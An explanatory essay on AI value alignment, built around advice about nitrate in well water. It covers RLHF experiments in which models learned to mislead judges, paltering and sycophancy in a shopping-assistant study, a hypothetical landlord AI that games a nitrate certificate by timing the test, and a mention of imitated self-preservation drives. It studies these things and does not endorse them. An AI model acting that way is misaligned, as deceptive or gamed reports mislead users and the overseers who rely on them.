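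For the well with 9 mg/L, this principle implies that boiling the water has at least as much expected utility for everyone affected as any other ethical option. The figure of 13.5 mg/L is strong evidence against that claim when bottled water is available.

Their third principle, respect for autonomy, makes less use of probabilities. In one example, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Kim and colleagues conclude that the first driver must brake, because failing to brake would certainly interfere with the pedestrian's plans, whereas the driver can rationally believe it possible to brake without being hit from behind, "even if this is improbable". This test gives the same answer whether the risk to the second driver is 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The family's decision about testing its well shows why the size of a risk can matter.

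The result of the generalisation test can also depend on how someone describes the plan. "I steal whenever I can get away with it" fails, since shops would improve their security if everyone did so. But a thief could add so many details that the plan applied only to him on one afternoon, and shops would have no reason to react. Kim and colleagues respond that a plan must state the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. For an AI system, somebody has to state those conditions honestly.

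*Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) repeats the proposal that machine learning should judge whether test propositions are true. This keeps learned associations out of the principles, but it makes the result depend on the learned system's factual accuracy. If the system has the false belief that boiling removes nitrate, it will misjudge the proposition about the well, and the formal logic will carry the error through to the conclusion. The procedure makes the error easier to find, though, because the false proposition is written out where a chemist can check it.

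### How much evidence is enough

An observer who checks a test proposition has to decide when to stop checking. The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that this decision always involves values:

1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
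4. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists make value judgements as part of their work.

Rudner compared the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Anyone would want much stronger evidence for the first.

In the well example, let *L* be the loss from using unsafe water. Using the well is better than buying bottled water when the risk that the well is unsafe is below 10/*L*, and better than testing first when that risk is below 2/(*L* − 10).

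| Loss from unsafe water | Use beats bottled water below | Use beats testing below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 10% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.2% |

If the evidence supports a 5 per cent risk, a household that would lose only 20 can reasonably use the water, but one that would lose 100 should test it first. Both have the same evidence, so they should estimate the same risk.

Stakes should change the decision but not the reported probability. If a system reports a risk of 20 per cent as a precaution when its evidence supports 5 per cent, users cannot weigh the actual risk against their own stakes. They may add a safety margin without knowing that the system has already added one. It would be better to report 5 per cent and recommend a test.

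In 1956 Richard Jeffrey objected that scientists need not accept hypotheses at all, since they could report probabilities and leave decisions to others. Rudner had anticipated this and replied that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. A researcher who reports a probability of 5 per cent has still decided that she had collected enough data, though this doesn't show that her report depends on values as much as "the water is safe" does. Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such choices also occur earlier in research, for example when a pathologist decides whether a borderline slide shows a tumour.

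When a chatbot replies "Yes, the water is safe", it has in effect applied a threshold that the user can't see and that perhaps nobody chose. The answer might be acceptable for a healthy adult but reckless for a newborn. Stating the risk lets the user set the threshold, although this helps only if the system's risk estimates are well calibrated. The system could also ask who will drink the water, since the answer can change how much evidence is enough.

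Official limits reflect the same kind of choice. For each contaminant, the EPA sets a goal at which it expects no risk to health, then an enforceable limit as close to that goal as is feasible, taking cost into account. For arsenic the goal is zero and the limit is 0.010 mg/L. For nitrate the goal and the limit are both 10 mg/L. The Minnesota Department of Health considers the nitrate limit protective against methaemoglobinaemia in infants on current data. EWG argues that it is too weak, citing studies that suggest long-term risks at lower levels. These positions are compatible to some extent, because a limit that protects against one illness may not protect against others. A system that treats 9.9 mg/L of nitrate as safe and 10.1 mg/L as unsafe has adopted a regulator's judgement about acceptable risk as well as a fact about chemistry.

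### Accurate beliefs combined with bad values

The bound of 2*e* assumed that the system had the right utilities. Suppose instead that it uses utilities *v*, also between 0 and 1, which differ from the right ones by up to *δ* for each outcome. Its estimate of an action's expected utility can then be wrong by up to *e* because of its beliefs and by up to *δ* because of its values. The same three steps as before give

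$$U(b)-U(c)\;\le\;2e+2\delta$$

Better measurements can reduce *e* to zero, but they do not change 2*δ*. If a system counts the costs of bottled water and testing but ignores the baby's health, it will recommend the untested well at any level of risk, so correcting its risk estimate from 2 to 20 per cent will not change its recommendation.

*Taking Principles Seriously* reaches a similar conclusion from philosophy, arguing that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) also separates the technical task of building values into a system from the question of which values to choose. Khamassi and colleagues concede that a system could meet all three of their conditions and still be misaligned, if it ranked values differently or intended harm. They quote the philosopher Kathinka Evers's observation that people are very good at interpreting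 human dignity so that only one ethnic group has it. People who do this may fully understand causes and intentions.

Accurate beliefs can even increase the harm. Suppose a landlord gives an AI system the single aim of obtaining a certificate that his well meets the nitrate limit. Nitrate in the well is above the limit for four months of the year. If the system believes that the level never changes, it picks a test month at random, and the well passes two times in three. If it learns how the level varies, it picks a month when nitrate is low, so the well always passes and the tenants lose the one-in-three chance that a test would have warned them.

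## Learning human values from text and from approval

The landlord's system would have served the tenants if it had aimed at safe water instead of a certificate. Hardly anyone can write down such an aim completely, so developers rely on training. A language model first learns from what people have written, which shows what they praise and condemn. Post-training then makes the answers people approve of more likely.

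A model that has never measured anything is better placed to learn about human values than about boiling points, because what people write is more closely tied to their values than to the temperature of water. The water on Mont Blanc would have boiled at the same temperature whatever Figuier wrote about it. A mother who writes that she would never risk her baby's health to save money is reporting something she knows better than anyone else. People also work out their values partly by arguing about them, and much of that argument is in writing.

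Text is therefore good evidence of what people value, although it over-represents those who write a lot. It is weaker evidence of how a value applies to a particular case, because that also depends on the facts. Observation alone cannot settle whether people are right to value something.

### What text carries and what it leaves out

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that language models absorb human values, including unstated ones, from human writing, along with knowledge. He defines values as systematic preferences and argues that nobody could program them all. Someone buying a household product may care about its price, safety, beauty, reliability and effect on the environment. Even with a list of 24 such criteria, nobody could say exactly how a product scores on each or how much each should count. People are also unaware of many of their values until something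 violates them. King Midas realized that he valued food only after he got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold.

This is a good argument that models can learn what people value. It doesn't show that they will act on those values, because a model can use its knowledge of what people find cruel either to avoid cruelty or to write a convincing threat.

Heylighen also holds that language models have no drive to preserve themselves or dominate others, because such drives evolved in organisms that have to keep themselves alive. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, including self-preservation. This is hard to dismiss on Heylighen's own account, because if text transmits values that nobody stated, it could also transmit motives that nobody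 wanted to pass on. Even if an imitated drive is not a real one, as Heylighen could reply, an agent that acts on it can do the same harm.

The case against relying on words is that they leave out structure or experience. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make the argument about structure in *Full-Stack Alignment*. A record that someone put her career before her friends doesn't show whether she was ambitious or under pressure. Preferences rank options without giving reasons, so they offer little guidance in a new situation. Edelman and colleagues also criticise written specifications, such as the constitutions and rulebooks that AI companies give their models, because these leave the model to decide what the words require. Their example is an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for using a slur they have reclaimed.

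Proponents of "thick" models of value want them to represent what a value is for and how it relates to other values. An assistant with such a model might work out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The proponents concede that the approach is still mostly theoretical. Their criticism is stronger against preferences than against text, which often does contain reasons, as in one of their own examples, "Free speech matters because it enables truth-seeking and democratic deliberation."

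It is harder to give a model experience. Heylighen thinks that feeling requires a vulnerable body, which a language model lacks. Still, a speaker can learn a good deal about an experience from other people's words, as people blind from birth do about colour. Researchers could partly test how much a model fails to learn this way by describing new situations to people who have been through something similar, such as caring for a sick baby, and comparing their judgements with the model's.

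### From what people do to what they ought to do

A model could predict those judgements perfectly and still give bad advice, if the people were wrong. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, base an objection on this. (The test propositions described above come from later work by the same three researchers.) Their starting point is that a conclusion about what someone ought to do never follows from facts alone:

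$$\forall c\,\forall p\,\big((Nc\wedge Gc)\rightarrow Np\big)$$

Here *c* is a conclusion and *p* is the full set of its premises. *Nc* means the conclusion is normative (it is about what is right or what someone ought to do), *Gc* means the conclusion is supported only by those premises, and *Np* means at least one premise is normative. "Few people tell the truth, so it is ethical not to tell the truth" fails this requirement because its only premise describes what people do.

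Kim and colleagues call a system's alignment "mimetic" if it imitates what people do, say or prefer. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter and soon repeated their racist abuse. An experimental robot wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians. This worked because the pedestrians were considerate. On a crowded New York street, the wheelchair might have learned to jostle. Learning from what people approve of is no safer than learning from what they do, because people can approve of injustice. In 1838, a constitutional convention in Pennsylvania voted by 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

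Kim and colleagues accept that adding the missing premise, "Machines ought to have our values," would make the argument valid, but they reject the premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. People don't even want to have all the values they observe in one another.

A better premise is that machines ought to act on the values people would endorse after careful reflection. Most people who cheat would not defend cheating as a general policy, so this premise avoids the objection. It also gives text an advantage over observed behaviour, because text contains people's criticism of cheating as well as accounts of it. But the new premise is also normative, so no amount of text can establish it, and nobody can directly observe what people would endorse after reflection.

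Kim and colleagues prefer to anchor a system to values that are worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. An anchored machine would always be honest, except in well-known cases such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is, whereas a mimetic one would be as honest as the average person. Anchoring makes the choice of values explicit, but people still have to make it, and they disagree about which principles and exceptions to adopt.

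### How approval becomes a reward

The commonest way of training on approval, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works as follows:

1. Developers collect prompts and have the model write two answers to each.
2. A rater reads both answers and chooses the better one.
3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
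4. They then train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The third step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here *r<sub>A</sub>* and *r<sub>B</sub>* are the scores of the two answers, and *P*(*A* ≻ *B*) is the probability that a rater prefers *A*. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The formula has no term for truth, so an answer's truth can affect its score only through the raters' preferences.

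Suppose a parent asks whether boiling will remove nitrate from well water. Answer *A* gives the unwelcome but correct advice to use bottled water, because boiling leaves the nitrate behind in less water. Answer *B* offers false reassurance, with exact instructions for boiling the nitrate away. The raters have no laboratory and little time, and 70 per cent of them choose *B*. To match their choices, the reward model has to score *B* higher than *A* by 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30.

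Training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. If these are the only two answers and training fully succeeds, it multiplies the original odds of *B* by *e*<sup>0.85/*β*</sup>, where *β* sets the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose the original model gave the false answer 20 per cent of the time. The trained model gives it 58 per cent of the time if *β* is 0.5, and 88 per cent if the penalty is weaker, with *β* at 0.25. The raters did not prefer the false answer as consistently as that, and none of them wanted to harm a baby.

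*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a more general result by Shapira and colleagues. If the original model's answers that endorse the user's opinion score higher on average than its other answers, a small amount of training will make endorsement more common. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a formal study of raters who see only part of a situation, gives the example of an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures her that they are growing when they are not. If she can see only the assurances, her ratings reward the system for giving them.

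### Experiments on approval and truth

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human judges. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote short programs. The researchers recruited 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

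| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, human ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct than before. The trained models invented more convincing quotations and statistics, and wrote tangled programs that passed the judges' own tests but failed the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded real correctness instead, the model became more accurate and misled people far less often.

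In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems in the experiment's code. In the story task, the reward model never saw the story, and the model being trained saw only the first few hundred tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. In 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the shortened text did not contain the answer. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could earn reward only by making its answers sound correct.

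When Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on general preferences with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. This is a clear case of preference training making a model more accurate. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the evidence accounts for much of the gain. They did not repeat the human judgements or either of the other two versions.

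Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real raters often lack information too. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but it shows what can happen when neither the model nor the source of its reward has the facts.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied a case where the model did have the facts. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced with indifference to whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it, but a bullshitter does not. To measure this indifference, they defined a Bullshit Index:

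$$\text{BI}=1-|r_{pb}(p,y)|$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gives a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, used as a proxy for the model's belief. The claim *y* is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user the statement is false. The correlation between the two is *r<sub>pb</sub>*. Suppose a model gives two statements a probability of 0.9 and two others a probability of 0.1. If it asserts the first pair and denies the second, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it consistently lies, denying the first pair and asserting the second, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1.

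In the main experiment, an AI shopping assistant helped a customer who could see only prices. For the cheapest product, the researchers varied what the assistant was told about the feature the customer wanted. They compared Llama-3-8b, a small open model, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed it after RLHF |
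|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by about 0.29. The model's multiple-choice answers suggested that its representation of the facts had not become much less accurate, but its claims to customers matched the facts less closely. The most harmful behaviour was paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Fact-checking each sentence separately would not detect it. After training, paltering was associated with almost twice as large a loss to the customer as before.

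These figures do not describe commercial assistants. The models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded satisfaction before customers could discover what they had bought. People also agreed poorly about which answers counted as paltering or empty rhetoric, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The claims in the table are easier to classify, though another language model judged them.

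Scientific American's opinion piece *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* applies Frankfurt's term more broadly. It argues that chatbots are always bullshitting, even when they are right, because they cannot care about truth and nothing in the process checks for it. It also raises the fair concern that words like "hallucination" shift blame away from the people who build and use the systems. But in the experiment, the shopping assistant's claims followed the facts available to it moderately well before RLHF, which weakened that connection. The blanket label leaves out how closely a system's claims follow the facts, which users need to know.

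### Agreement with the user against the evidence

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user's opinion against the evidence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* reports that Sharma and colleagues found it in several commercial assistants in 2023. They also found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views, so part of the problem lay in the ratings. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2026 Nature study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which reported that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

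Ratings may only partly explain sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that most earlier evidence is observational and often leaves unclear whether the reward model, the training algorithm or both make sycophancy worse. Developers need better ratings if the reward model is at fault, but a stronger penalty for changing the model during training might help if the algorithm exaggerates a small bias.

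Sycophancy is also difficult to measure. Many tests let a model answer, have the user object, and count any change of answer as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that some of these changes may reflect uncertainty. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of one of two answers, and a user who is right about such questions 70 per cent of the time chooses the other. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in its own answer should fall to 39 per cent, so it should switch. If it had been 95 per cent sure, its confidence should fall only to 89 per cent, and it should not switch. A test that ignores the model's initial confidence would count a switch in either case as sycophancy. A fairer test would also vary who objects, since a chemist's disagreement about nitrate is better evidence than a stranger's.

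### Rewarding what someone can check

One remedy is to base rewards on outcomes that a machine or an instrument can check. Wen and colleagues saw an improvement when they rewarded real correctness. However, such a reward is limited by the quality of the check. In their programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed two simple tests, and the model learned to pass simple tests. Many questions about advice or values have no automatic check.

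Another remedy is to give raters more evidence. In the nitrate example, suppose each rater receives a laboratory report on the boiled water, and 95 per cent now choose the true answer. The same training method, with *β* at 0.5, then reduces the probability of the false answer from 20 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

*RLHS* (2025) describes a version of this for outcomes that haven't happened yet. Before raters judge the advice, they see a simulated outcome, such as how a purchase turns out for the customer. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and users remained highly satisfied. The method depends on an accurate simulation. If the simulator is built on the false belief that boiling removes nitrate, the simulated baby will stay healthy and the raters will reward the wrong answer.

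Developers can also make honesty an explicit rule. This is useful where raters would reward a pleasant falsehood, because the rule forbids the model to state one and the raters to reward it. The rule has to cover false impressions as well as false sentences, or a model could comply while misleading people with true statements. Someone also has to check whether the model follows the rule, which is harder than checking facts.

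*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains the difficulty by distinguishing truthful answers, which match the facts, from honest ones, which match the speaker's best guess. Suppose a model's internal best guess for the boiling point of water on Mont Blanc is 58 °C, but it answers 85 °C because it has learned that raters expect that figure. The answer is truthful but dishonest, and developers who reward true answers would reward it. They might not discover the dishonesty until the model faced a question on which the raters were wrong. Rewarding truth in training therefore doesn't guarantee honesty elsewhere, although an honest model that is capable and knows enough will also be truthful.

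### Separating "someone wrote this" from "this is true"

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, proposes to remove the reward for pleasing people. He and his colleagues introduced "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and developed its central component, the Predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true. It should have no goals of its own but still be able to forecast what people and other agents will do.

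The design has three stages. In the first, a program rewrites the training data so that each item records either an observation or a claim. Measurements, completed computations and proofs count as observations. The program records almost everything else as a claim, with its source and date. For example, the sentence "Boiling removes nitrate" on a web page becomes "This page stated in 2015 that boiling removes nitrate," which is true even if the original sentence is false.

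In the second stage, the Predictor learns to explain these records. For every recorded claim, the possible explanations of why somebody made it must include that the claim is true. Others might be that the writer was mistaken, copied someone or wanted to sell something. A companion component, the Explainer, generates possible explanations in ordinary sentences, and the Predictor estimates the probability of each. In the third stage, a guardrail in ordinary software blocks an answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of some specified harm too much.

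A calculation with invented numbers shows what the separation achieves. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50 per cent probability that boiling removes nitrate. It estimates that a household advice page would contain this claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because writers confuse nitrate with bacteria. One such page raises the probability to 60 per cent, and nine copies of the page add nothing. Then a laboratory measures more nitrate per litre after boiling than before, a result with a 1 per cent chance if boiling removes nitrate and a 95 per cent chance if it doesn't. The probability falls below 2 per cent. A model trained only to continue household advice pages would still recommend boiling, because most of those pages contain that advice.

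Training must also never reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers once it is in use. This rules out training on users' approval, and with it the pressure towards sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues argue that it also makes a dangerous Predictor unlikely. To bring about a complicated disaster, a Predictor would have to underestimate the risk of harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Few possible Predictors would do that by chance, and training gives no reward for it. Their theorem puts this as

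$$P(\text{dangerous})\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could increase that share. As a hypothetical example, if at most one Predictor in a million were dangerous in any group, and training could make dangerous Predictors at most a hundred times more common, the probability of getting one would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect both quantities to be small, but the theorem does not provide values for them.

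### Whether the design is feasible

There is no algorithm yet for the first stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what the rewriting program must achieve but not how to build it. The calculations are also far too large to do exactly, and the claims about accuracy hold only as computing power grows without limit.

A deeper difficulty is that what people wrote can fit more than one account of the world. In the nitrate example, the result depended heavily on the estimates of 90 and 60 per cent. If the misconception were so widespread that writers would recommend boiling whether or not it worked, their pages would provide no evidence about nitrate. The Predictor could learn this only from measurements, or from writers who had made some.

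Bengio and colleagues assume that facts are usually the simplest explanation of what many different people write, but accept that this assumption needs testing. It is plausible for the boiling point of water, which thousands of people have measured for different purposes. It is much less plausible when everybody has copied a mistake from the same source. Labelling testimony correctly prevents a system from treating it as observation, but the system still lacks the observations themselves.

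The Predictor might also contain knowledge that it does not express. Bengio and colleagues reduce this risk by making the Explainer state its reasons in sentences, which the Predictor then evaluates. They acknowledge that parts of the network might still hold knowledge that never appears in those sentences. Their guarantee also doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of agents that developers build around the Predictor.

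### Who chooses the goals

Scientist AI treats moral claims like any other testimony. It records "Torture is wrong" as the fact that a particular person said so, which people can accept whatever their moral views. Bengio and colleagues say their design doesn't guarantee finding moral truth. The design therefore doesn't overcome the objection that facts about people's opinions don't settle what anyone ought to do, and it leaves the choice of values to whoever configures the guardrail.

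That person has to decide what counts as harm. Heylighen asks whether a system that avoids harm should refuse to tell people how to obtain marijuana, junk food or an abortion, and people who agree about all the physical facts will still answer differently. The same person also sets the threshold for blocking an answer. The guardrail compares log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm, with and without the answer. An answer that raises a risk from 1 to 2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.70, and one that raises it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69. A single threshold would therefore treat the two answers almost alike, though the first adds 10,000 times as much risk. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm, so each kind of harm may need its own threshold.

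Research on alignment has given this choice little attention. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on the subject and found that most did not define values and relied on preferences instead. The reliance on preferences is less surprising given that they selected papers citing four influential works, at least three of which were about training on human feedback. The lack of definitions is harder to explain by this selection, because they excluded papers that mentioned value alignment only in passing.

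Smart and colleagues also point out that developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate answers. This makes rating cheaper but gives people fewer opportunities to contest the values a system learns. If a language model wrongly advises boiling well water to remove nitrate, the model rating that advice may make the same mistake, and no parent or chemist would be involved to object.
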